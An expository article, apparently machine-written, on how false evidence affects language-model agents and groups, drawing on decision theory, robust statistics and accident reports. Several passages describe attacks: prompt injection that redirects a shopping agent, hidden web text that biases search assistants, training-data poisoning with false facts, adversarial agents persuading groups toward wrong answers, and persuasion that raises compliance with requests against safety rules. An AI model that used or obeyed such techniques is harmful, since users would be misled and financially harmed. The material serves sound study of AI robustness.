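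These questions have no right answer, so none of the shifts counts as a decision loss. An agent that believes 45 posts are a fair sample of opinion is right to move towards them, but it should move less if it learns that somebody picked them. Usman told the models that an untrusted ranking system might have favoured one side and that they should not treat the number of posts as representative. The warning reduced the shift by an average of only 0.025 points, which could be due to chance. Some movement may still be reasonable, since a one-sided set of posts can contain good arguments.

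Three versions of GPT-5.6, running in OpenAI's Codex agent, were less affected. The largest shift was 0.40 points, and no shift was statistically significant after Usman allowed for the number of tests. Each test had only 20 pairs of runs, and Usman does not take the results as proof that these agents resist selected evidence.

Financial advice is easier to grade. *Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used test cases in clean and manipulated versions, and counted a decision as correct if it matched the one supported by the clean evidence and the client's needs. GPT-5.5 changed some of its recommendations after reading invented endorsements and claims of urgency, although it had information about how much ready cash the client needed. Huang and colleagues also trained smaller models, rewarding correct decisions and reasons based on the clean evidence. This raised the decision accuracy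 of models with 8 billion parameters by up to 29 percentage points.

In these tests, the manipulated material never contains useful information, so an agent can score well by ignoring everything from outside. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this choice and measure whether a decision rests on sources the client has authorised, regardless of whether an outside claim is true. A real adviser who followed the same rule would miss a true warning from a stranger.

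Adding an option that nobody wants can also change a choice. Suppose a shopper is torn between a basic phone at $300 and a premium one at $600. If the shop adds a mid-range phone at $599, the premium phone looks like a bargain. Psychologists call the mid-range phone a *decoy*. An agent that maximises expected utility would not change its choice between the first two phones unless it learned something new about them from the third.

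Liu and He (2024), in *The Decoy Dilemma in Online Medical Information Evaluation*, tested for a similar effect in web pages about COVID treatments. Language models rated a false page as more credible when it appeared with a more conspicuous false page, the decoy. The effect occurred across more topics and conditions in the models than in people. Larger and newer models were better at telling good information from bad, but they were also more likely to raise their ratings because of the decoy. The study measured ratings, not choices of treatment, and the models date from 2024 or earlier.

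### Shopping agents

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured shopping agents' mistakes in money. They asked models to choose between two products with the same ratings, specifications and price, after adding one sentence to one product's description. They then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. The size of the increase measures how strongly the sentence influences the model. The table gives results for headphones.

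| Sentence added | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-seller, chosen by over 10,000 customers | 12.9% | 1.8% | 13.4% |
| Number one best-seller, chosen by over 100,000 | 21.4% | 8.0% | 15.1% |
| Recommended by audio experts | 19.8% | 1.6% | 14.0% |
| Only a few left in stock | 1.6% | 0% or less | 0% |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it", against "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" | 22.3% | 7.6% | 0% |

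Buecheler and colleagues treated the sentences as true and gave the models no hint that they were false. If 10,000 customers really chose a product, that is some evidence of quality, and paying a little more for it can be sensible. Suppose instead that a seller invents the claim and the two products are identical. When the prices are equal, the false claim changes about half of GPT-4o's choices, because the model picks that product every time instead of half the time, but the shopper loses no money. When the product costs 12.9 per cent more, GPT-4o still buys it half the time, so the shopper loses an average of about 6.5 per cent of the lower price.

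The effect in the last row of the table does not require a false claim. The same fact can be worded positively (nine in ten buyers keep the product) or negatively (one in ten returns it). GPT-4o accepted a price more than 22 per cent higher for the product with the positive wording, or about $29 more on a $130 pair of headphones. For coffee machines, it still preferred the positively worded product at the highest increase tested, 26 per cent. Llama-3.3-70B was indifferent between the two wordings.

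Counting choices at equal prices would hide most of these differences. GPT-4o chose the product with few left in stock 95 per cent of the time and the one with the "buyers keep it" wording only 72 per cent of the time, but the "buyers keep it" wording had 14 times as much influence as low stock when measured in money. The relevance of a recommendation also mattered. "Recommended by audio experts" was worth only 1.9 per cent on a coffee machine, while a recommendation from relevant experts was worth 21.6 per cent.

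A high figure can mean that the added sentence is persuasive or that price has little effect on the model's choices. Nova Micro, a small Amazon model, kept choosing some products at more than double the price. But when two products were identical except for a 10 per cent difference in price, and neither had an added sentence, it chose the more expensive one 44 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet tended to choose products with expert recommendations when prices were equal, but chose the alternative if it was slightly cheaper.

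The order of the products also influenced choices. GPT-4o picked the first of two products in 56 per cent of trials. Being first was worth at most 3.2 per cent of the price on highly price-sensitive models, and 14 per cent on GPT-4o mini. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) also found large position effects that differed between models, and warned sellers that upgrading a model can change its choices. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its figures may not hold for current shopping agents.

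*Incumbent Advantage* (2026) tested how false claims in product descriptions, including invented clinical trials and invented endorsements by dermatologists, affect models that recommend products. It reports that these claims were effective at influencing the models' recommendations, and calls for platforms to check such claims.

A shop can also influence an agent through the questions it asks the customer. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) compared a neutral question with one designed to favour a sponsored product, in 40 simulated purchases. The agent chose the sponsored product 40 per cent of the time after the neutral question and 70 per cent after the targeted one. The targeted question did no harm in the 16 purchases where the sponsored product was the best choice. In the other 24, it lowered the customer's utility by an average of 0.09. Only 12 of those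 customers were worse off, and they lost about 0.18 on average. The agent always stayed within the customer's budget, so a check on spending alone would have found nothing wrong.

### When the facts pass a check

False information can also enter a model through training, which leaves no document to inspect. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", and trained otherwise identical copies on the true versions. They asked each model directly whether it considered Paris or Berlin more likely to be the capital, then used a game to test whether its answers led to the right decision.

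In the game, another program must pick the capital from eight cards, each naming a city. It asks the model seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital is one of four named cities. Each city has its own pattern of right answers, and the program picks the city whose pattern is closest to the answers it received. The patterns differ enough that a single wrong answer never changes the pick. The table shows results for four of the eight models after 1,000 training statements about each capital.

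| Model | Chose the false capital in the direct check | Chose it in the game, true training | Chose it in the game, false training | Right in the game, true training | Right in the game, false training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% | 6.9% | 21.3% | 56.5% | 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% | 13.4% | 88.1% | 61.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 95.8% | 88.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% | 2.7% | 99.4% | 96.1% |

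The direct check suggests that these models had almost completely accepted the false capitals, but most of their decisions in the game were unaffected. This is partly because the game tolerates a wrong answer. But even on single questions that separated the true capital from the false one, the Qwen2.5-0.5B trained on the false capitals favoured the false side on only 42 per cent of boards.

Training on a false statement also caused errors that had no obvious connection with it. Gemma-2-9B made the right choice 26 percentage points less often, but chose the false capital only 10 points more often. Most of the extra mistakes were other cities, so a test that looked only for the false capital would miss them. If some of a model's answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, its answers as a whole may fit Madrid best.

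A model could also pass the direct check on a fact and still make bad decisions based on it. After training on 500 false statements for each capital, Qwen2.5-0.5B still favoured the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. Yet those 15 cases produced 26 of the 63 decisions that changed from the true capital to the false one. The corresponding number between two models trained on true statements was 3. The false statements had greatly weakened the model's preference for the true capital without reversing it. The true capital had been overwhelmingly more likely than the false one, but was now only about 1.2 times as likely for each *token*, the small piece of text that a model handles at a time. A yes-or-no check cannot detect this change because it shows only which capital the model favours, not how strongly.

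Further training on true statements restored the answers to the direct check but not the decisions. In this experiment, the model answered questions and a fixed rule made the choice, so an agent that makes its own choices might behave differently.

Tian and Rizoiu also trained models on real Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. The posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 arsonists in New South Wales. In fact, 183 people had faced legal action, and police had charged 24 of them over deliberately lit fires. Models trained on the posts mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 accounts of the fires, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts. Many of these accounts left out the false number but kept the story, so a check for the number would have missed them. The claim appeared in seven of nine briefings written for the public, whose readers might then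 act on it.

### Which facts matter to a plan

None of these experiments establishes in advance which false facts should change a decision. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) calculates which missing facts should change one. Its benchmark, Ask2Decide, has 43 planning tasks, such as assigning nurses to shifts or drivers to routes. The agent receives a request and incomplete records. An operator knows several further facts but reveals them only if the agent asks about the right person or object.

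A solver, which is a program that finds the best plan for a fully specified problem, measures how much each missing fact matters. A plan's loss is the fraction by which it falls short of the best plan, or 1 if nobody could carry it out. Let T₀ be the problem without the missing fact, T₁ the problem with it, and ℓ(x; T) the loss of plan x in problem T. The fact's regret is

Δ = min over plans x of max{ℓ(x; T₀), ℓ(x; T₁)}.

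This is the minimax regret of an agent that does not know which problem it faces and chooses the safest plan. If one plan is best in both problems, Δ is zero and the agent does not need to ask.

In one task, the agent plans the shortest rides for two vehicles. According to the records, vehicle 1 must return by 11:40, but today it has to be back by 10:00. The earlier deadline has a regret of 0.353 because meeting it adds 35.3 per cent to the total distance. Tang and colleagues pair it with a *twin*, a fact that sounds just as important but leaves the best plan unchanged. Here the twin is vehicle 2's 10:40 deadline. An agent that understands its own plan should ask about vehicle 1 before vehicle 2.

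False information can change the profit an agent expects without changing the plan it chooses. In a task about blending sweets, the highest possible profit at current prices is $2,800. With an outdated price for glucose syrup, the agent would expect $3,250 but choose the same blend, so it would still earn $2,800. With an outdated price for maltose, it would expect $5,110 and choose a different blend.

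The four models that Tang and colleagues tested asked about irrelevant facts almost as often as relevant ones. They uncovered 39 to 52 per cent of the relevant facts and 32 to 41 per cent of their irrelevant counterparts. Their first plans were impossible to carry out in 58 to 98 per cent of tasks, compared with 5 to 28 per cent when they had all the facts from the start. The best model's average loss was 0.60, up from 0.03 when it had all the facts.

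Agents could revise a plan that the operator rejected. When people acted as operators on 22 tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's first plan was impossible in 33 per cent of cases, and its plan was still impossible in 8 per cent after up to two revisions. After a wrong plan, 43 per cent of people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7 per cent of replies from an ordinary language model playing the operator.

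The same method could measure the effect of false facts. About half of the hidden facts already change a number in the problem, so the agent starts those tasks with an outdated figure. The loss from believing a false fact can be greater than the regret from not knowing a true one, for the following reasons:

1. An agent that believes the false version chooses the plan that is best for it. That plan has no loss in the false problem.
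2. The larger of the plan's two losses is therefore its loss in the true problem.
3. Δ is the smallest value that this larger loss can take for any plan, so the agent loses at least Δ.

The vehicle task shows how much greater the loss can be. If somebody falsely tells the agent that vehicle 1 must return by 10:00, the agent plans rides that cover 35.3 per cent more distance than necessary and loses exactly Δ. If the true deadline is 10:00 but the agent believes the 11:40 deadline in the records, its plan misses the true deadline and the loss is 1. The regret is 0.353 in both cases, although only the second plan fails.

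An experimenter could give the agent a false version of a fact that matters to its decision in some runs, and a false version of a matching fact that doesn't in others. Asking the agent to repeat the facts would show whether it believed them. Comparing its plan with one made on true facts would show whether its choice had changed, and the solver could calculate the loss. An agent might believe both falsehoods equally often but lose only from the one that matters, about vehicle 1. The experiment would also show whether agents check a suspicious fact more carefully when an error would cause a larger loss.

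Planting one false fact at a time would not be enough to test how much harm each can do. In the vehicle task, a rule that no passenger may ride for more than 25 minutes has a regret of zero if the other records stay as they are, but 0.141 once the agent knows the other facts. A false version of the rule could therefore seem harmless in such a test but still lead to worse decisions in use.

### Instructions hidden in the evidence

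False evidence changes what an agent believes about its options, but the agent still tries to find the best one for its user. Prompt injection can replace that goal. Usman separates the two because none of the posts about remote work told the models to do anything, so a filter that looks for hostile instructions would have let them all through.

Suppose three shops sell the same headphones for $100, $115 and $180. A false endorsement at the second shop might persuade an agent to pay $115 and lose $15. The same endorsement at the third shop would probably fail, because an agent that is still comparing prices will not pay 80 per cent more for a recommendation. But if the agent obeys a line of text telling it to buy the most expensive pair, it loses $80, even if it knows all three prices and correctly believes that the headphones are identical.

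The margin between options therefore protects an agent from false evidence but gives little protection once the agent's goal has changed. The 2ε limit does not help either, because the loss can occur even when every estimate is exact. When decision loss is split into two parts, the loss from wrong beliefs is zero and the whole $80 comes from the step between belief and action. Okcu and colleagues' method might not detect the problem, because it infers an agent's values from its choices. If the agent obeyed the planted line often enough, buying expensive headphones would look like its preference and the measured gap would be small.

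Wording that makes a product attractive can also make a model more likely to comply with requests. Buecheler and colleagues describe an experiment with 126,000 conversations that tested whether three leading models would keep to their safety rules. Persuasive techniques such as appeals to authority raised the share of requests that the models fully or partly carried out from 35.3 to 51.3 per cent. The requests appeared openly in the prompt, so these figures do not measure how often prompt injection succeeds, which depends on a model following text that its user did not write.

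Retrieval systems can turn an instruction to one model into false evidence for another. In *The Illusion of Choice*, the system that presented the evidence was instructed to slant it, and the people and agents who made the decisions received the slanted evidence. Checking their inputs for instructions would not have revealed the cause. Buecheler and colleagues also describe a study in which text on web pages made publicly available search assistants promote one seller's products and disparage its rivals' products. When many sellers used such text, the assistants recommended all of their products less often.

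## Groups and multiple sources, some of them wrong

An agent with several sources can compare them, and the way it combines them affects how much damage one bad source can do. Suppose five thermometers in a wine cellar read 10, 10, 11, 11 and 1,000 degrees. The bad reading raises the mean to 208.4 degrees, but the median, the middle reading when they are in order, is 11.

### Medians and breakdown points

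The *breakdown point* of a rule is the largest share of its inputs that can be false without being able to move its result arbitrarily far. A single false reading can move the mean by any amount, so the mean has a breakdown point of zero. For the median of five readings, this would take three false readings. If only two are false, the median still lies between the lowest and highest genuine readings. Davies and Gather (2005) trace the idea to work by Hampel in 1968 and 1971.

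*Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators* (2019) gives the median's breakdown point as k/n when there are n = 2k + 1 readings, which is 2/5 for the five readings in the cellar. For ten readings it is 0.4 rather than 0.5, because the median of an even number of readings is the average of the middle two. For the same reason, the median tolerates only one bad reading with four thermometers, the same as with three.

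A rule that ignored the thermometers and always returned "10 degrees" would never break down, but it would be useless. *Equivariant* rules follow the data, so adding 5 to every reading adds 5 to the result. As *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) explains, no equivariant rule can have a breakdown point above one half, and the median reaches that limit. If three of the five thermometers agreed on a false temperature, the readings alone would not show which group was genuine.

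The median keeps out wild errors, but a faulty reading can still shift it slightly. If the broken thermometer should have read 10, the median would have been 10, and the fault has raised it to 11. An owner who switches on the cooling above 10.5 degrees would then do so by mistake. This will usually do little harm, since the cellar was already close to the threshold. The median also needs more data than the mean when the readings are good. With many thermometers whose errors are random and normally distributed, it needs about 57 per cent more readings to be equally precise.

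### Voting and shared errors

For a yes-or-no question, taking the median amounts to taking a majority vote. The Marquis de Condorcet analysed such votes in 1785. If each voter is right with the same probability p, which is above one half, and their errors are independent, a majority is more likely to be right than one voter, and its accuracy approaches 100 per cent as the group grows. This is *Condorcet's jury theorem*. Three voters who are each right 70 per cent of the time produce a correct majority with probability

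p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 0.343 + 0.441 = 78.4 per cent.

If each voter is right 40 per cent of the time, the majority of three is right 35.2 per cent of the time, and adding voters lowers that figure further.

If the three voters always agree, the majority is right 70 per cent of the time, the same as one voter. Voters' errors usually overlap only in part. Suppose all the voters read the same newspaper, which misleads them on one question in five. Each is right 30 per cent of the time on those questions and 80 per cent on the others, which still averages 70. The table compares this group with independent voters and with a group in which one member always votes for the wrong answer.

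| Voters | Independent errors | One liar, the rest independent | Same newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 78.4% | 49.0% | 76.0% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 65.2% | 78.6% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 85.0% | 80.6% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 80.0% |

Adding independent voters to a group can overcome the influence of one liar, but a larger group is more likely to be wrong on questions where the newspaper its members all read is misleading.

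The majority can be right less often than it would be if the three voters always agreed. If exactly two of them are wrong on 45 per cent of questions, each pair equally often, and all three are right on the rest, each voter is right 70 per cent of the time but the majority only 55 per cent. If no two voters are wrong on the same question, the majority is always right. One therefore cannot infer much about the group's accuracy from that of its members without also knowing how their errors overlap.

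### Speaking in turn

Voters can lose their independence just by hearing each other. Suppose 101 people, each right 70 per cent of the time, answer aloud one after another. Each person counts their own private judgement along with the earlier answers and goes with the majority, or with their own judgement if there is a tie. If the first two speakers agree, the third and everyone after will give the same answer, even against their own judgement. If the first two disagree, their answers cancel out and the third speaker relies on their own judgement, as the first did.

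The group therefore follows the first pair to agree, and that pair is right with probability 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or 84 per cent. A liar who speaks first lowers the group's accuracy to 59 per cent. A secret vote by the same 101 people would almost never be wrong, with or without the liar. If members write down their judgements before they talk, the group can still use what each of them knows.

### Agreement among parties that may lie

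Sometimes several parties must take the same action even though some of them may lie and none of them sees all the messages. Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease proved in 1982 that this is possible only if fewer than a third of the parties are liars, so a group with m liars needs at least 3m + 1 parties.

Suppose a head office tells two shops, A and B, whether to recall a product. Honest shops must act alike, and if the head office is honest they must follow its order. One of the three parties may be a liar. No rule can meet both requirements:

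1. In one case, the head office is honest and orders both shops to recall the product. Shop B lies to shop A and claims that its order was to keep selling. A must recall the product, because the head office is honest.
2. In another case, the head office is the liar. It orders A to recall the product and B to keep selling, and B truthfully tells A what its order was. A has received exactly the same messages as in the first case, so it recalls the product again.
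3. B is in the mirror image of A's position. The head office told it to keep selling and A reports a recall, so by the same reasoning B keeps selling. The two honest shops act differently.

A third shop solves the problem. Each shop passes its order on to the other two, then follows the majority of the three orders. If one shop lies, each honest shop has two true copies and one false one. If the head office lies, all three shops are honest, so they compare the same three orders and reach the same majority.

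The proof assumes that every message arrives unaltered, and that the receiver knows who sent it and can tell when one is missing. It also assumes that a liar can misreport what others said. If parties can sign their messages with signatures nobody can forge, the one-third limit disappears, because B can no longer invent an order from the head office. The limit doesn't apply to thermometers in one cellar, because a single reader sees them all and a faulty one cannot show different temperatures to different people.

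Parties can agree in this sense and still be wrong. If an honest head office orders a recall because of a mistaken laboratory result, the shops will all agree and all be wrong. The honest parties also follow a fixed rule, so nobody can talk them into changing their answers, as can happen to language models in a discussion.

### One misinformed member or three

Becker and colleagues found that a relevant false passage makes a single model less accurate. They also had three copies of the same model discuss 395 questions. For each question, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B, two of the three models in the experiment, had confirmed that the false passage supported a wrong answer. One, two or all three members of the group read the passage, and none was instructed to deceive. Depending on the rule, the group either voted anonymously after three turns, with more turns if there was a tie, or gave the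 answer of whoever spoke last.

Any such group might do well only because the uninformed members outnumber the misinformed one. Becker and colleagues therefore also took a majority vote of three separate answers from the same model, without discussion and with the same number of copies reading the passage.

With one misinformed member, discussion was never significantly better than this simple vote. On moral questions, voting after discussion was 7 to 12 percentage points worse for all three models. With two or three misinformed members, discussion helped GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B on every kind of question, by up to 24 points when the group voted and up to 29 when the last speaker decided. Discussion also helped Llama-3.3-70B on moral questions, and on factual ones when all three members were misinformed, but on common-sense questions it was about 7 points worse than the simple vote.

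When all three members have read the false passage, they usually make the same mistake, so a vote does little to correct it. In a discussion, a member that still gives the right answer may persuade the others, but discussion recovers only part of the loss. Groups in which all three members were misinformed scored 14 to 47 points below groups in which none were. On common-sense questions, one misinformed member caused 25 to 28 per cent of the loss that three caused.

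Whether it was better to take a vote or use the last speaker's answer also depended on how many members were misinformed. With one misinformed member, a vote beat the last speaker's answer by 6 to 13 points for every model on moral questions and for GPT-OSS-120B on common-sense questions. Most of this difference came from discussions in which the misinformed member spoke last and so decided the answer alone. With three, the last speaker's answer was about as good as a vote or up to 9 points better.

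When uninformed members disagreed with the misinformed member, they adopted its answer no more often than they adopted each other's answers when they disagreed among themselves. But the misinformed member disagreed with the others far more often, which gave it more chances to change their answers. Others also adopted its answer more often when it spoke last in each turn (24 to 62 per cent of cases) than when it spoke first (0 to 17 per cent).

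Without any false passages, a vote among three copies was within 4 points of a single copy's accuracy, and discussion changed the result by at most another 4. Three independent voters who were each right 80 per cent of the time would have gained almost 10 points by voting. Copies of one model share much of their training and therefore many of their mistakes, so the jury theorem, which assumes independent voters, gives little reason to expect them to gain from voting. Discussion also used 10,000 to 50,000 tokens per question, compared with 900 to 4,800 for the simple vote.

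Becker and colleagues also added a checking agent that listed unsupported claims just before the vote, after the members had already stated their answers. It changed between 2 and 25 per cent of final answers but never raised accuracy, and on moral questions it lowered the accuracy of two models by 7 or 8 points.

### Members who argue for a wrong answer

Groups face a harder test when one member deliberately defends a wrong answer. In *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024) gave one of three members a wrong answer and told it to convince the other two. The group discussed each question over three rounds and took a majority vote. There were 100 questions each on general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and law, and every test ran five times.

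Between the first and last rounds, groups using GPT-3.5 became 20 to 30 percentage points less accurate, and groups using three small open models became 9 to 25 points less accurate. In all of these groups, the other agents came to agree with the adversary more often. Groups using GPT-4o lost about 6 points on general knowledge and medicine but gained 3 on misconceptions and 9 on law, and their agreement with the adversary fell. All of these models are at least two years old, so the losses may be larger or smaller with current ones.

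Better arguments made the adversary more effective. When the adversary wrote several arguments and another program picked the most convincing one, GPT-3.5's loss on misconceptions rose from 26 to 32 points, and GPT-4o went from a gain of 3 points to a loss of 5. Giving the adversary background documents made little difference to GPT-3.5.

Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026) reach similar conclusions in *When collaboration fails*, published in *Scientific Reports*. They report that one persuasive adversary lowered a group's accuracy by 10 to 40 per cent and raised agreement on wrong answers by more than 30 per cent. They also found that choosing the best of several arguments, or fetching documents to support them, could strengthen the attack, even when the documents matched the question poorly. Simple warnings in the prompt were not a reliable defence.

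Neither study found that extra members or extra rounds of discussion reliably protected the group. In the voting table, by contrast, a group with one liar did much better with eleven voters than with three, because the liar could not influence the extra voters. In a discussion, the adversary can argue with the new members too, and if it persuades one of them, it gains a second advocate.

Accuracy also treats hesitant and confident mistakes as equal. *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2025) proposes a measure for debates in which one debater argues for the truth, another argues for a falsehood, and a model judges between them. The measure counts a wrong verdict more heavily when the judge reports high confidence in it. This brings it closer to decision loss where people act on confident answers and check doubtful ones, but it depends on models reporting their confidence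 accurately.

### One deceptive witness

In the experiments so far, every member could try to answer the question alone. In *When Truth Is Distributed*, Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) split the evidence among five agents so that none had enough to answer without the others. They wrote 120 stories in which people move an object from place to place, and gave each agent one character's view. The agents had to work out where the object ended up, and two or three honest agents together had enough information to do so.

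In one story, a turnip starts in a pantry. Amelia moves it to a blue box, Hannah moves it to a green bottle and Lucas returns it to the pantry. Only Hannah and Lucas see the last move. Mason has already left, so he truthfully reports that he last saw the turnip in the bottle. Hannah describes what she saw in the honest version, and in the deceptive version she falsely adds that the turnip later went back to the bottle.

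Yan and colleagues ran all the stories with groups of five copies of GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4 Pro or Grok 4.5. Each agent answered privately before hearing from anyone, again after reading everybody's testimony, and again after each of three rounds of public discussion. Agents could answer "Unknown". In both versions, the researchers left the deceptive witness out of the count and required three of the other four members to agree.

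The share of groups that found the right place fell from 72.5 per cent with an honest witness to 14.2 per cent with a deceptive one. Grok 4.5 did best of the three models when everyone was honest and worst when one witness lied; its success rate fell by 79 percentage points.

Some of this fall was unavoidable. Yan and colleagues built the deceptive versions so that two accounts fitted the testimony. Either Hannah was unreliable and the turnip was in the pantry, or Lucas was unreliable and it was in the bottle. The agents knew that at most one member might be unreliable, but not which one. A member who had not witnessed the last move therefore could not tell where the turnip was and had good reason to answer "unknown". Even a group of perfect reasoners would often have failed to reach a majority for the correct location.

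About half of the failed groups, or roughly four in ten of all the deceptive runs, settled on the false place. These groups made a further mistake, because they trusted one witness over another without enough reason. The other failures ended without a majority for any place. Grok 4.5 does not look worst when judged by votes for the false place. The share of those votes rose by 38 points for Grok and by 44 for each of the other two models, though the difference could be due to chance. Grok also answered "unknown" more often, and a search party given that answer can still look in both places.

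Most of the damage occurred when the agents read the testimony, before they discussed it. Before any testimony, more than three quarters of the answers were "unknown" and no group had a majority for the truth. Immediately after the agents read it, the gap between the honest and deceptive versions was about 85 per cent of its final size. Discussion then moved each kind of group further in the same direction. Honest groups improved from about 62 to 72.5 per cent, while majorities for the false place became 16 points more common in the deceived groups.

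The lie also misled the group when the liar took no part in the discussion. In a further test with GPT-5.5, the witness gave one statement and then left. The remaining members found the truth in 93 of the 120 stories when that statement was an empty placeholder, but in only 37 when it was a lie. Honest members kept repeating and defending the false account.

By the end of the discussion, 71 per cent of statements by the three members who had not seen the last move supported the deceptive witness, and 25 per cent supported the honest one. Mason's report was true but out of date, and it seemed to confirm the lie, which helps to explain this result. Every story had one or two such reports. The models also used little or no extended reasoning, and might have weighed the testimony better with more.

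Yan and colleagues added three observers with no evidence of their own. Observers who only read the discussion reached a majority for the truth 32 times, compared with 31 for the participants, but chose the false place only 18 times, compared with 51. When the observers also spoke, majorities for the false place fell by 90 per cent, but majorities for the truth fell too. This is useful where a wrong answer is much worse than no answer.

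### When talking helps

Groups need discussion when their members hold different pieces of evidence. A secret vote would have failed in every one of Yan and colleagues' stories, because hardly anybody knew the answer at the start. But relying on each other's evidence also makes a liar powerful, since the others can rarely contradict a member about something nobody else saw. A second witness helps only if the group compares the two accounts before drawing conclusions from either.

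Honest groups can also fail to use what their members know. Yan and colleagues describe research finding that human groups tend to discuss what everybody already knows and stay close to their first opinions. How much of their unshared information members reveal predicts the quality of the decision better than how long they talk. In a similar test of language models, agents could combine evidence once one of them had mentioned it, but struggled to notice that others might have information they hadn't shared. Private judgements protect a group from following its first speaker, but members also need to report the evidence behind their judgements.

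Agents gain less from discussion when they all have the same evidence, as they do in most debate experiments. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* attributes poor results to the agents' incentives, both when they must defend opposing positions and when they aim for consensus. Neither format directly rewards an agent for being right.

The order of speakers can change the result even when the evidence stays the same. Zhang, Liu and colleagues, in *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, found that assigning different viewpoints to particular positions significantly affected accuracy in reasoning tasks. *Adversarial robustness of LLM-based multi-agent systems for engineering problems* studied a team leader with an advisor who gave misleading advice. The number, order and even names of the agents strongly influenced whether the leader accepted a wrong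 solution.

Using different models should make shared errors less common, but the most influential model may not be the most accurate. In *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis*, three models discussed photographs of plants. Qwen-VL cited Grok 4.20's reasoning 324 times when explaining why it had changed a diagnosis. Grok was among the least accurate of the three, and changed its own diagnosis in only 1.3 per cent of cases. *Disagreements in Reasoning* (2025) found that models which reason at length before answering are harder to persuade, and are far more persuasive when they share that reasoning. Such a model may help a group resist false claims, but if it is misinformed itself, it may spread them very effectively.

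Members can also mistake repetition for confirmation. Suppose one witness is right 70 per cent of the time, and three other members repeat the account without seeing anything themselves. The account still has a 70 per cent chance of being true, assuming both possibilities were equally likely at the start. A listener who treats the four statements as independent evidence multiplies the odds by 7/3 four times and becomes 97 per cent confident. Yan and colleagues traced this kind of repetition through their discussions. By the last round, members who relied only on the false account were on average 2.7 steps from the original testimony, compared with 1.3 steps for those who relied only on the true one. The researchers recommend that systems record where each claim came from, so that agents can tell a witness from someone repeating a witness's account.

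## Failures and near misses in systems in use

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet between Singapore and Perth when its nose suddenly dropped. The drop threw almost everyone without a fastened seat belt against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) traces the accident to false readings from one of three units that measured, among other things, the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air. The other two units were working normally.

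### Why three sensors were not enough

The wings lose lift when the angle of attack is too high, so the aircraft's flight computers lower the nose when the measured angle passes a limit. The computers follow fixed rules and do not compare the expected utilities of different actions. They used the median of the three units' readings for most measurements, but they averaged sensors 1 and 2 for the angle of attack because sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right side of the aircraft. If the aircraft slipped sideways, sensors 2 and 3 could both be wrong in the same way, and a median would then exclude the accurate reading from the sensor on the left.

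To protect this average, the computers compared each reading with the median. If the reading from sensor 1 or 2 was too far from the median, they kept using the last good value for 1.2 seconds. If the difference lasted more than one second, they rejected that unit for the rest of the flight. Otherwise, they accepted the next readings after the 1.2 seconds without comparing them with the median. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau describes how these rules handled different errors.

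| Error | Effect on the angle the computers used |
|---|---|
| One sensor jumps to a very wrong value and stays there | None; the computers reject the unit |
| One sensor drifts further and further from the truth | Brief and minor, until the computers reject the unit |
| One sensor gives a single short false reading | None |
| One sensor gives two short false readings, with the second present 1.2 seconds after the first began | The second false reading enters the average |
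| Two sensors are wrong by a similar amount | The computers reject the accurate sensor |

Airbus had foreseen the last case and considered it extremely improbable, but nobody had noticed the one before it. In a simulation that reproduced the first drop, the true angle was 2.3 degrees and the second false reading was 50.6, so the average jumped to 26 degrees. The median would have stayed at about 2.3. The designers had used the averaging rule to guard against two sensors being wrong together, but a single faulty sensor could occasionally defeat it.

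For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots could not counter the command with their controls. The aircraft fell 650 feet, which did little harm at that height. The same fault would have been very unlikely to cause a crash near the ground. Below 500 feet, the computers waited two seconds before responding to a high angle, and they would have rejected the unit within that time. A second mechanism that lowered the nose worked only at high speed with the wheels and flaps up.

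At least 60 passengers were seated without their seat belts on, and they were injured at a much higher rate than those wearing theirs. Airbus later changed the rules, and the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (2011) reports that false data from any one unit can no longer affect the result.

On the Boeing 737 MAX, an automatic system called MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time. Soon after take-off on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, false high readings made it push the nose down repeatedly. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total. Comparing the two sensors would have shown that they disagreed, though not which was wrong. MCAS also followed a fixed rule, but the 737 pilots had much less height in which to recover than the Qantas pilots, and the false command kept returning. The day before the first crash, another crew had the same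 fault on the same aircraft, but they switched off the motor that was moving the tail surface and landed safely.

### A false tweet and a two-minute fall in share prices

At 13:07:50 on 23 April 2013, the Associated Press's Twitter account falsely reported two explosions at the White House and said President Obama was injured. The US Department of Justice later charged members of the Syrian Electronic Army, a hacking group that supported the Syrian government, and alleged that one of them had broken into the account.

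*Fast Traders Make a Quick Buck* (Baldauf and Mollner, 2016) examined trading in Toronto that day. A fund that tracks large US companies fell by 0.95 per cent in just over two minutes, and recovered just as quickly after two journalists wrote that hackers had taken over the account.

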